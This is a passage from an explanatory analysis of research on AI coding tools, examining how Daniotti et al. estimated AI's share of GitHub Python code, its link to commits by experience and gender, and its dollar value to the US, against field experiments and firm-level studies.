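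The developer's commits have no reason to respond to an increase that didn't happen. When the data contain many such false changes, AI use seems to vary a lot with little effect on output, and the estimated coefficient shrinks towards zero. In the simplest case, the regression finds on average

*β* × *V* / (*V* + *E*),

where *V* is the variance of the real changes in AI share and *E* is the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, the estimate is half the true value, and an increase of 3.6% would really be about 7%. Comparing developers only with themselves makes the problem worse. It discards the lasting differences between heavy and light users, which are mostly real, and keeps the errors.

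In the preprint, the researchers tested this by running the regression on the same developers with different window sizes, up to 20 functions. Random errors partly cancel out in an average, so widening the window from eight functions to 20 should reduce the standard deviation of the error in the average by more than a third. The estimates for commits and for new combinations rose as the windows got wider, as expected. According to the published paper, correcting for measurement error increases the estimates substantially, though its main text doesn't give the corrected figures.

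Measurement error makes 3.6% a lower bound only if nothing else pushes the estimate up. It shrinks the whole association, including any part that comes from new projects. If the corrected figure were 7% and new projects accounted for half of it, the effect of AI itself would be about 3.5%, almost the same as the published estimate, because the two errors would nearly cancel.

### What commits leave out

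Commits vary enormously in size, and developers decide how to divide up their work. The developer effect accounts for stable habits, but not for habits that change with AI use. For example, a developer might start committing after every answer from ChatGPT, or paste in a whole feature and add it in a single commit.

More commits per quarter also doesn't necessarily mean more work per hour. Developers might enjoy programming with AI and spend more evenings on it. They might switch to Python from another language, in which case the study would count their new work but not the work they stopped doing in the other language. Daniotti et al. also cite evidence that leading open-source developers with access to AI spend less time managing projects and more time coding, which would raise their commits without necessarily raising the total amount they get done.

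Much of the extra code may never reach users. Demirer and colleagues measured output at several stages, up to releases, the numbered versions of a program that developers publish. They estimate that Copilot's original autocomplete, one of the main tools in use during the GitHub study's period, raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. For developers who also used agents, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. These figures average each person's percentage change, and someone who rarely commits can easily double their output, so they aren't directly comparable with the 3.6%. But they suggest that commits overstate the gain in finished software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. Their estimates for releases cover only the minority of developers who had published releases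 before adopting the tool.

The commit count also doesn't measure quality. Hao He and colleagues compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month, the number of lines added rose to between three and five times its usual level, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which looks for likely faults without running the program, rose by 30%, and the complexity of the code rose by 41%. Both stayed higher, and they found that these problems later slowed the projects down.

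Poor code can even increase the number of commits, since the commit that introduces a bug and the one that fixes it both count. The GitHub study can't show how often this happened. Cursor's agent makes larger changes than the tools most developers used before 2025, and only 118 of the 806 projects were written mainly in Python, so the fall in quality in those projects may not apply to the GitHub study. Daniotti et al. suggest that future research could measure quality by how projects resolve reported problems, which changes they merge and how thoroughly they test their code.

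## Which developers use AI most, and which gain from it?

In 2024, AI wrote an estimated 37% of the Python functions from Americans who had just joined GitHub and 27% of those from the most experienced users. Yet Daniotti et al. found a clear link between AI use and output only among experienced developers. Researchers who ran randomised experiments with an earlier tool concluded instead that less experienced developers gain more.

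### Newcomers and veterans

The researchers measured experience as years since a developer's first recorded activity on GitHub. Their records start in 2011, according to the preprint, so everyone active by then is grouped together as the most experienced. They use "early-career" and "senior-level" for developers with short and long records on the site, whatever their job titles.

Years on GitHub only roughly indicate years of programming. An engineer who wrote private code for a bank for two decades and published her first project in 2023 counts as a newcomer, less experienced than a 25-year-old who opened an account at school. Anyone who opens a second account starts again from zero. If professional experience is what reduces AI use, these errors hide part of its effect, and the real gap between beginners and seniors is wider than ten percentage points.

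Developers who have been on GitHub longer tend to use AI less. In the preprint, the AI share was about 5 percentage points lower for developers with five years on GitHub than for newcomers, 8 points lower for those with ten years and 10 points lower in the most experienced group. Experience explained less than 1% of the variation in AI share between developers. Some of that variation is measurement error, but presumably many veterans used AI heavily and many newcomers hardly used it.

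The comparison covers a single year, so it can't separate the effect of experience from that of generation. Developers with one year on GitHub in 2024 had joined after ChatGPT came out, while those with ten years had learned to work without it. Today's newcomers might use less AI as they gain experience, or they might keep using it as much as they do now.

The classifier might also mistake beginners' code for AI-written code more often, for example because beginners copy the tidy style of tutorials. The preprint's estimates for 2019 offer a rough check, since they should be close to zero. They lie between −4% and 8% for all experience groups, so a bias of a few points is possible, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

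### Men and women

Daniotti et al. found no difference in AI use between men and women. They inferred gender from first names with Gender-Guesser, a program that looks up each name in a country's dictionary, here that of the United States. If the program gave no confident answer, they put the developer in an "unknown" group.

People who use a nickname or initials mostly end up in that group. Immigrants can be assigned the wrong gender. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy, so an Italian man working in Boston could count as a woman. The paper also notes that the inferred gender may not be the one a person identifies with.

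Such mistakes make men and women look more alike than they are. They affect the women's figure most, because most GitHub users are men. If 10% of users are women and the program labels 2% of the men as women, about 15% of the people it labels as women are men. Any real difference in AI use between the two groups would then appear about 15% smaller.

In the preprint, the AI share was 1.5 percentage points lower for men than for women, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.6 points lower to 1.6 points higher, which rules out a large gap but not a small one. Most earlier studies found a gender gap in AI use, perhaps partly because they compared men and women in different kinds of work, whereas everyone in this comparison publishes Python code on GitHub.

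### The split in gains

Among experienced developers, a rise in AI share from zero to 29% was associated with 6.2% more commits per quarter. This figure comes from the same regression as the 3.6% estimate for all developers. Among early-career developers, Daniotti et al. found no statistically significant change. The increase in new combinations of libraries was also limited almost entirely to experienced developers. Daniotti et al. don't state in the main text how many years on GitHub separate the two groups.

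The first preprint did not report this split. It reported only that newcomers used AI more, and the authors expected this to narrow the productivity gap between junior and senior developers, other things being equal. By January 2026 they had reversed that view. In Corvinus University of Budapest's *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026), Wachs said "the gap is widening, not closing". Daniotti told Utrecht University that "beginners hardly benefit at all".

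The statistics don't fully support either remark. An estimate is "not significant" when its confidence interval includes zero, but that interval can also include large effects. Suppose the early-career estimate was 2%, with a standard error (invented here for illustration) of 2 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from −1.9% to 5.9%, so early-career developers might have gained nothing, or almost as much as the 6.2% estimated for experienced developers.

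To show that experienced developers gained more, the researchers would have to test the difference between the two estimates. The main text reports no such test. In the example, the difference is 4.2 points and its standard error is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points, so its confidence interval runs from −0.7 to 9.1 points. The difference wouldn't be significant, even though the senior effect would be significant and the early-career effect wouldn't.

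The missing early-career estimate would be about 1% if both groups had equal weight in the overall result of 3.6%.

### Why experience might help

Daniotti et al. suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. If ChatGPT uses a command that a library no longer supports, an experienced programmer may recognise the problem at once, while a beginner might spend an afternoon on it.

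Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some support. The company analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had Claude rate how much each user knew about the task. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of them without producing any code, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%.

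However, Anthropic rates how well users know the task, not how senior they are, so it would class a senior engineer asking their first question about the Rust language as a beginner at Rust. The rating also depends partly on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, so a bad session could itself make someone look like a novice.

Daniotti et al. also suggest that AI lets senior developers spend less time on coordination and more on coding. They cite Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues' *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (2024), which found that leading open-source developers with access to Copilot shifted from managing projects to coding. But the main effects in that study were greater for developers of relatively lower ability, which is some evidence against the theory that the most capable people gain most.

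Extra coordination may also take up the time saved. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* found that Copilot use increased code contributions to a project by 5.9% but was associated with an 8% increase in coordination time. If AI helps everyone submit more code, the senior people who run a project may have more to discuss and review.

### Other reasons for the early-career result

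Some newcomers to GitHub are students. A student with five exercises to hand in will make roughly the same number of commits with or without ChatGPT, but will finish sooner with it. Someone who maintains a popular project always has more to fix, and can use the time saved to make more commits. The difference in commits would then reflect how much work people had waiting, and would show little about how well they used AI.

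Newcomers also have short records, and the regression depends on changes in a developer's AI share. Someone who joined in 2023 and used ChatGPT from the first day has few such changes to measure. Beginners change quickly in other ways too. A beginner who is improving may write more of her code without AI and commit more often, so her AI share falls while her output rises. That would pull the early-career estimate below the true effect of AI.

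Measurement error probably also lowers the estimated effect more for newcomers, because AI use is harder to estimate for someone who writes few functions. If AI raised commits by 9.3% in both groups, but measurement error cut the estimate by a third for experienced developers and by two-thirds for newcomers, the estimates would be 6.2% and 3.1%. Comparing developers with equally long records and similar numbers of functions would show how much of the difference between the groups remains.

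### The field experiments

The main contrary evidence comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* by Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), two of whom worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They analysed experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer that gave randomly chosen developers early access to Copilot in 2022 and 2023. Random assignment should make busy spells and new projects equally common in both groups. Across 4,867 developers, using Copilot increased completed pull requests by 26%, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Cui and colleagues report that less experienced developers gained more.

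That finding comes from Microsoft alone, since only its data included seniority. In September 2022 the company offered Copilot by email to about half of 1,746 developers. Only 8.5% of them signed up in the first two weeks, and sign-ups reached 42.5% only after reminders the following February. Microsoft ended the experiment early, in April 2023, because developers in the control group wanted the tool too.

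Because so many developers ignored the offer, comparing the two groups directly understates Copilot's effect on those who used it. Cui and colleagues therefore scaled up the difference, which enlarges the random error in the same proportion. In the first 29 weeks, developers offered Copilot completed 3.9% more pull requests, which scales up to 22% for those who took up the offer.

The table shows their preferred estimates of the gain from using Copilot at Microsoft. Each p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the two groups' true gains were equal. Tenure is time at the company, and developers are split at the median, which is between two and four years. A build is an attempt to turn code into a working program.

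| | Junior level | Senior level | p-value | Short tenure | Long tenure | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 40% | 7% | 0.13 | 39% | 13% | 0.21 |
| Commits | 21% | 16% | 0.77 | 27% | 8% | 0.28 |
| Builds | 29% | 13% | 0.47 | 35% | 9% | 0.26 |

The less experienced group has the higher estimate in every comparison, but none of the differences is significant. Junior and senior developers gained almost equally in commits, the measure used in the GitHub study.

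The difference between junior and senior developers is significant when Cui and colleagues compare everyone who was offered Copilot with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it. Juniors who got the offer completed 13% more pull requests than those who didn't, and seniors completed 8% fewer. The researchers caution that such figures mix the benefit of Copilot with people's willingness to use it. But juniors were only slightly more likely to try it, with 79% having done so by the end of the data against 74% of seniors. Low uptake can shrink a gain without turning it into a loss, so either the offer slowed senior developers down or the 8% drop is partly due to chance.

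### Why the results differ

The two studies may conflict less than their abstracts suggest, because neither has shown a significant difference in gains between the two groups among people who actually used AI. Most of the estimates would fit moderate gains for both groups at Microsoft and smaller gains on GitHub.

If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that the studies looked at different people. Microsoft's junior developers were paid professionals with a steady supply of work and colleagues who reviewed their code, and many newcomers to GitHub have neither. The studies' categories also differ, since a programmer with 20 years' experience who had just joined Microsoft counted as short-tenure.

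The gap between junior and senior developers may also depend on which outcome is measured. At Microsoft, it was wide for pull requests and narrow for commits, so a study of commits alone would have mostly missed it.

Differences between the tools are a less convincing explanation. The experiments tested only Copilot, and a beginner can check one of its lines more easily than a whole function from ChatGPT. But Demirer and colleagues found that the least active developers had the largest percentage gains with every kind of tool. Commits rose by 85% among the least active quarter of autocomplete users and by 21% among the most active. With agents that work alongside the developer, the gains were 217% and 62%.

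Less active developers aren't necessarily inexperienced, and their larger percentage gain amounts to fewer extra commits. The least active autocomplete users averaged 0.9 commits a week, so an 85% gain adds less than one commit a week. The most active averaged 24.4, so a 21% gain adds about five.

### Seniority and coding agents

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that experienced developers have readily adopted coding agents. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations that used Cursor, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter summary. More experienced developers wrote more plans before coding. They also accepted the agent's code 6% more often for each additional standard deviation of experience, according to the summary site Plushcap. At Microsoft, long-tenure developers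 had accepted slightly fewer of Copilot's suggestions, though that difference could be due to chance.

A high acceptance rate could mean that experienced developers give better instructions, or that they choose tasks an agent can do. It doesn't show how much time they save. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that AI tools slowed 16 experienced developers down by 19%, but included no junior developers for comparison.

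Senior developers may now also be the heavier users. In a 2026 survey by the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, 63.5% of engineers at staff level or above used coding agents, compared with 55% of all respondents, according to the TianPan.co blog post *Staff+ engineers lead AI adoption at 63.5%*. These percentages measure how many developers use agents, not how much of their code AI writes, so junior developers could still have a larger share of their code written by AI.

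An experiment registered in 2026 should give a more direct answer about who gains. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett et al. (2026) plan to measure six components of expertise before participants start work, including coding knowledge, career experience and skill with AI, and then test whether the benefit of AI grows with each one. Their outcome is a score for the quality of the work, so it won't depend on how people divide their code into commits.

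### Jobs and skills of junior developers

Daniotti et al. warn that the split in gains makes the future of early-career developers uncertain, but their data don't cover jobs or pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no widespread loss of jobs, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

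The 19% is relative to employment of young people in less exposed jobs. If that had grown by 5%, for example, their employment in the exposed jobs would have fallen by about 15%. The exposed occupations include software development, where the number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell by 20% between October 2022 and July 2025, according to a newsletter by Yesha Sivan on the 2025 version of the paper.

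Critics dispute how much of this AI caused. Fortune (2026) reports that they challenged the findings as soon as the first version appeared, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues had controlled for other economic shocks. ADP Research, part of the company that supplied the payroll data, found that the United States already employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. That decline came early for AI to have been its main cause.

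Even if AI reduced junior hiring, this wouldn't show that junior developers gain less from using it. A company might hire fewer juniors because AI does the simple tasks they used to do, while the juniors it still employs get more done with AI.

Beginners also need to learn, and the fastest way to use AI may not be the best way to do that. ITPro describes an Anthropic experiment in which some participants generated code and then studied how it worked, while others asked the AI to explain it. Both groups took longer to finish but understood more. A beginner on GitHub who did the same might make fewer commits that quarter but become a better programmer.

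## How does the 3.6% gain compare with experiments, and what is it worth in dollars?

Daniotti et al. found a 3.6% gain in commits, which is small compared with the results of early experiments. In one, developers with GitHub Copilot finished a task in less than half the usual time. Using both kinds of result, Daniotti et al. estimate the value of AI coding to the United States at $4 billion to $167 billion a year.

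### Access, time saved and commits

Field experiments like the one at Microsoft start by measuring the effect of offering a tool, which depends on how many people use it. If a company offers Copilot to 100 developers and the 40 who use it each get 20% more done, average output rises by 8%. If 80 developers used it with the same gain per user, average output would rise by 16%.

Laboratory experiments measure how long developers take to finish a set task. If a tool halves that time, they can finish twice as many such tasks per hour, so a 50% time saving is a 100% gain in output per hour. Similarly, a 21% saving is a 27% gain. But developers don't spend the whole week on tasks like the one in the experiment.

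A large time saving on one task can be consistent with a 3.6% rise in commits, because commits per quarter depend on all of a developer's work and on what she does with the time she saves. Suppose she works 40 hours a week and spends four of them writing small programs from scratch. A tool that cuts this time by 55% saves her 2.2 hours. If she uses all of it for more work at her usual pace, her output rises by about 6%. If she spends half of it in meetings, her output rises by about 3%.

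### The experiments behind the paper's higher estimates

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked 95 freelance developers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript. Those with Copilot took 55.8% less time than those without it. The task suited Copilot because an HTTP server is a standard program with many examples in LLM training data, and the developers wrote it from scratch.

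Paradis and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2024 with engineers at Google, who finished a task about 21% faster with the company's internal AI tools. *Who is using AI to code?* cites both results. According to *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity*, a summary of eight studies, the Google estimate has a wide confidence interval, and engineers who spent more of their day on code gained more. Paradis and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for other tools or later years.

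Daniotti et al. reduced these results in proportion to AI use to apply them to the average American developer. The preprint of *Who is using AI to code?* multiplies 55% and 21% by an AI share of 30% to get 16.5% and 6.3%. The published paper gives a range of 6.0% to 15.7% for a share of 29%. Multiplying 55% and 21% by 29% gives almost the same range, so the researchers probably kept the method.

This scaling assumes that developers in the experiments went from no AI to 100% AI and that every additional percentage point helped equally, but either assumption could be wrong. If Copilot wrote 60% of the code in the experiment by Peng and colleagues, a 29% share should produce about half of the 55.8% saving, or 27%. Developers may also turn to AI first for the work where it helps most, in which case the first 29% would help more than the next 29%. Daniotti et al. looked for such uneven benefits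 in their own data and found little evidence of them.

Even after scaling, the experimental results are larger than 3.6%. Daniotti et al. think measurement error in developers' AI shares is the most promising explanation. They add that the experiments may have included people who gain more from AI.

### A trial in which AI slowed developers down

By contrast, a trial by Becker and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that AI slowed developers down. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had forecast a speedup of 24%, and afterwards they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. This misjudgment is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask developers how much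 time AI saves them.

These developers resemble the experienced GitHub users in Daniotti et al. more closely than the freelancers who built a server from scratch do. Those experienced users had the largest gain, 6.2% more commits. The AI tools of early 2025 were also close to those in use when the GitHub data ended. The two results are hard to reconcile if both measure productivity. But a developer who enjoys working with AI may put in more hours and make more commits even if each task takes longer. The GitHub data also include new projects, where AI may help more than in a large codebase that a developer already knows. And 16 people are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

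The published paper doesn't cite this trial, which came out in July 2025. Scaled to a 29% AI share like the other experiments, the trial's result would imply that work took about 5.5% longer, far outside the range of 6.0% to 15.7%.

METR then ran a second experiment, but announced in February 2026 that the data gave an unreliable signal (METR, 2026). More developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. And it could not reliably measure time for people who ran several agents at once.

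*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* quotes METR's finding that 30% to 50% of the developers who took part withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. If AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the others, it saves her 25% overall. But if she withholds half of the tasks on which it helps, the experiment will show a saving of only 17%.

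METR concluded from conversations with participants that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. That is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. It also concerns newer tools, so we can't use it to check the 3.6% figure for 2024.

### More code, but not much more software

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied whole companies. Their data come from Jellyfish, which helps companies track their engineering teams, and cover 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. This comparison isolates the effect of AI only if the firms would otherwise have developed in similar ways. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption often depended on matters such as legal approval, which have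 little to do with a firm's growth.

| Change after a firm adopted the tool | AI assistants | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All the increases for agents are statistically significant, but for assistants only the 9% increase in commits is. That increase is the most useful comparison for the 3.6%, because both are gains in commits from broadly similar tools in ordinary work. The 9% is an average over everyone at the company, including people who never used the assistant, so the gain for actual users was probably larger.

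Chen and Stratton then checked whether the firms finished more work. They counted resolved issues in Jira, a program for tracking tasks, and completed "epics" (whole features or projects). Both rose slightly after adoption, but not significantly. For agents, the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The firms might have been completing the same number of larger issues, so the researchers used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change.

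Code review seems to be the bottleneck. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. An agent can write a change in minutes, but if a colleague needs an hour to check it, the company can release only as many changes as its reviewers can handle.

Demirer and colleagues, at MIT and the Wharton School, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They estimate that autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. The total gain rose to 140% with the addition of agents that work alongside the developer, and to 180% with the further addition of agents that work on their own. The autocomplete gain alone is 11 times the 3.6%. Part of the difference comes from large percentage gains among people who rarely commit, but even the most active quarter of autocomplete users gained 21%.

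The gains are smaller for measures closer to finished software. Among developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool, lines of code rose to 17.3 times their earlier level, the number of changed files to 3.9 times, commits to 2.8, pull requests to 2.5, projects to 1.5 and releases to 1.3.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the output of one stage rises by a factor *G* and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage rises by a factor of

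[*θ* × *G*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *θ* measures how much a stage depends on the output of the previous one. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of that output can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, which means that extra output replaces very little human effort. Twice as much code is therefore of limited use without more people to review it.

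DeepTech's *MIT追踪10万名开发者，揭示了AI编程的转化真相* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives *θ* as about 0.75. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files by at most 59%. The limit falls to 32% for commits, 20% for pull requests, 14% for projects and 9.5% for releases. The limit for releases is close to the 10% increase that Demirer and colleagues found for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Agents can raise releases further because they also take over some of the later stages.

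Demirer and colleagues looked at the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for open-source programs. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, especially on Apple's and Chrome's stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of the four. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, according to DeepTech. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or users need longer to find them.

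These studies suggest that 3.6% underestimates the extra code that AI tools produced. It doesn't clearly underestimate the extra finished software, and the distinction between code and finished software matters a lot for the dollar figures.

### What the United States spends on programming

Daniotti et al. begin with the amount that employers pay for programming. The preprint estimates how much of the work in each of almost 900 occupations is programming, rather than adding up programmers' salaries, because programmers also go to meetings, and statisticians, engineers and online merchants write code too.

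The researchers took workers' tasks from O*NET, a US database that lists about 20 tasks for each occupation and how often workers do them. For instance, about 35% of online merchants process customers' payments daily. O*NET doesn't record how long the tasks take, so the researchers converted frequency into time in two ways. First, they assigned a share of the working day to each frequency, such as 25% for all tasks that workers do several times a day, and divided that time among the tasks. Second, they gave every task a weight based on its frequency, from 0.5 for "yearly or less" to 1,920 for "hourly or more", and scaled the weights to add up to a full working year.

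They then asked Llama 3.3, an open LLM from Meta, how much of each task was programming. They used three prompts. One had a rough five-point scale, another had a six-point scale with percentages, and the third asked for a percentage and gave 15 worked examples.

Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people at $80,000 a year, and they spend 10% of their time on a task that is 90% programming. Multiplying these figures gives $720 million, which goes into the total. The researchers did this for every task, once with wage and employment data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and once with the American Community Survey, which also covers the self-employed. Combining two ways of estimating time, three prompts and the two data sources gave 12 totals, ranging from $440 billion to $746 billion for 2023.

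The choice of prompt affected the total most. The rough scale gave totals of at least $641 billion, while the two more detailed prompts gave no more than $533 billion. Most of that gap comes from tasks that have little to do with programming. One is locating pipes and wires before digging. Llama rated it 2 out of 5 on the rough scale, which the researchers counted as 12.5% programming. The detailed prompts still gave 5% or 5.5%, though the right answer must be close to zero.

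Small errors like this add up because so many people do such work. If Llama wrongly classed as programming 2% of the work in jobs whose wages total $5 trillion a year, the total would be $100 billion too high. The researchers compared their results with O*NET's own ratings of how important programming is in each occupation and found correlations of 0.76 to 0.80. So the method ranks occupations sensibly, but these correlations can't show that the total is right, because doubling every estimate would not change them.

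The published paper estimates that coding labour costs $637 billion to $1,063 billion a year, enough to pay 4 to 7 million people $150,000 each to do nothing but program.

### From labour costs to the value of AI

Daniotti et al. multiply this cost by the gain in productivity, which assumes that the additional code is worth as much as the rest. A 3.6% gain is then worth between $23 billion (3.6% of $637 billion) and $38 billion. If AI helps only with Python, which accounts for about 17% of the code on GitHub, the value drops to between $4 billion and $6 billion. If AI helps with all code and the gains are as large as in experiments, the value is between $38 billion (6.0% of the lowest cost) and $167 billion (15.7% of the highest).

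| | Gain in productivity | Coding labour per year | Value of AI per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, main estimate | 3.6% | $637–1,063 billion | $23–38 billion |
| Published, only Python gains | 3.6% | 17% of the above | $4–6 billion |
| Published, experimental gains | 6.0–15.7% | $637–1,063 billion | $38–167 billion |
| Preprint, main estimate | 2.4% | $400–600 billion | $9.6–14.4 billion |
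| Preprint, gains in commits and pull requests from other studies | 8.2% | $400–600 billion | $33–49 billion |
| Preprint, gains in task time from experiments | about 16% | $400–600 billion | $64–96 billion |

The range of $23 billion to $38 billion reflects uncertainty about labour costs but not about the 3.6% gain, so it is not a confidence interval. In the preprint, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in commits extended about 38% above and below the estimate. The same relative margin would put the published gain between 2.2% and 5.0%, and its value between $14 billion and $53 billion. These ranges don't account for doubts about cause and effect.

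### Why the estimate more than doubled

The main estimate of the gain's value rose from $9.6–14.4 billion in the preprint to $23–38 billion in the published paper, although the American AI share fell slightly. The whole increase comes from two inputs. The estimated gain in commits went from 2.4% to 3.6%, which by itself raises the value by half, and the estimated cost of coding labour rose by 59% at the low end and 77% at the high end.

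Employee benefits probably explain most of the rise in labour costs. The preprint adds up wages, while the published paper refers to "labor costs" and cites a government release on what employers pay in total. In a later edition of that release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2023), an average hour of work cost employers $43.07, of which wages made up $29.70. The total is 1.45 times the wage. Multiplying the preprint's lowest and highest wage totals by 1.45 gives $639 billion and $1,082 billion, very near the published figures. (In the Complexity Science Hub's press release, Feng describes the published sum as "wages", which is misleading if it includes benefits.)

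Other inputs also changed. The preprint used wage tables for 2023, while the archive *Data from* contains tables for 2024 and a newer edition of O*NET. The archive also lists 10,000 random draws of salaries for an analysis of uncertainty, so the published range may come from a simulation instead of the 12 separate totals. The preprint rounded its totals down to $400–600 billion, although the highest was $746 billion.

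The preprint's top figure of $96 billion is also based on an inconsistent average. The researchers got a gain of about 16% by averaging three estimates. They had scaled two of them, 16.5% and 6.3%, to an AI share of 30%, but not the third, the 26% from the field experiments by Cui and colleagues. Scaling the 26% the same way would lower it to 7.8% and the average to 10.2%, for a value of $41 billion to $61 billion. The published paper replaces the preprint's average with a range of 6.0% to 15.7%.

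### Are more commits worth more money?

The main estimate assumes that 3.6% more commits means 3.6% more value. That is doubtful, because Demirer and colleagues compared the stages of production and found that autocomplete raised commits by 36% but releases by only 10%. If releases are the better measure of value and the same ratio holds here, 3.6% more commits means only about 1% more value, or $6 billion to $11 billion a year.

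This is a rough guide, since releases miss a lot of useful work. A company may use a program internally without publishing a numbered version, and a release can contain one correction or a hundred new features. But commits probably overstate the value more than releases understate it.

The dollar value could also be higher. The 3.6% gain is an average over everyone in the sample, including newcomers, for whom Daniotti et al. found no significant gain. Experienced programmers presumably do most of the paid programming in the United States, and applying their 6.2% gain to all of that work would give $39 billion to $66 billion. Correcting for measurement error could raise the estimate further.

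If developers made the additional commits by working longer hours, those hours meant more wages to pay or less free time, and the estimate deducts neither. It also doesn't deduct the price of the tools, but that was comparatively small in 2024. Five million Copilot subscriptions at $10 a month would have cost $600 million a year.

### Is Python typical?

The $4–6 billion case is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that AI adds nothing in languages other than Python, which is hard to believe when developers in Peng and colleagues' experiment saved more than half their time writing JavaScript. LLMs have also learned from a lot of code in other common languages.

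The 17% is also an imperfect measure of Python's share of spending because it describes code on GitHub, while the labour costs cover all paid programming. That includes writing database queries and the short scripts technicians use to manage a company's computers, both of which Llama was instructed to count. Such work rarely appears in open-source projects.

Extending the result from open-source code to company code, in any language, is a bigger step. The main estimate assumes that AI wrote about 29% of company code and helped as much there as it did on GitHub. Chen and Stratton found that commits rose by 9% after firms adopted assistants, which makes a 3.6% gain seem believable for companies. Their results on completed work are less helpful because they are compatible with both a 3.6% gain and no gain.

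### Does the cost of code measure its value?

Daniotti et al. value code at what it costs to write. This is a reasonable starting point for a small increase in code, because a company will normally hire another programmer only if the work is worth at least the cost. The code companies already had may be worth far more than they paid for it, but AI did not add that code.

The assumption is weakest for code that exists only because AI made it cheap to write. Suppose a feature would take a programmer an hour, at a cost of $100, and the company thinks it is worth $30. Nobody would write it without AI, but with AI it takes ten minutes, so the programmer adds it, and it adds $100 to the estimate. The many new apps with almost no users may be an extreme case.

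On the other hand, anyone can copy open-source code for free. A developer who spends two hours fixing a popular library may save thousands of companies some trouble, and an estimate based on labour costs includes none of that benefit.

### What if code gets cheaper?

When something becomes easier to produce, its price usually falls. Daniotti et al. point out that cheaper code saves buyers money and lowers the income of those who write it. The savings are mostly a transfer from programmers and software companies to their customers, so they affect who benefits more than they affect the total benefit.

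The total shrinks a little because each additional piece of code is worth less than the one before. If every 1% increase in the amount of code lowers its price by 2%, a 15.7% increase is worth 13.6% of current spending, and the top of the experimental range falls from $167 billion to $144 billion. A 3.6% increase lowers the price much less, so the bottom of the main range falls only from $23 billion to $22 billion. Daniotti et al. likewise report that falling prices mainly affect their upper bound.

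Some evidence suggests that AI lowers prices. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) found that, across the US economy, industries that use AI more intensively charge their customers less. Lower labour and materials costs explain part of the difference. This result is a correlation and covers AI in general, not just coding tools.

The amount of paid programming may change too. In a Federal Reserve paper, *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) found that employment in programming-heavy occupations has grown much more slowly since ChatGPT's release, even after allowing for slowdowns in the industries where programmers work. If AI caused this, some employers took their gains as lower labour costs instead of more code. In a given year the two are worth about the same, since producing 3.6% more with the same staff is equivalent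 to producing the same amount with 3.5% fewer staff. But Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment at firms that adopted AI, which suggests such savings were still small.

Daniotti et al. conclude that AI coding is most likely worth at least tens of billions of dollars a year to the United States. This assumes that commits are a fair measure of value and that AI raised output in other languages as much as in Python. If either assumption is badly wrong, the value in 2024 could have been under $10 billion.

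## Does the 29% agree with what companies say about their own code?

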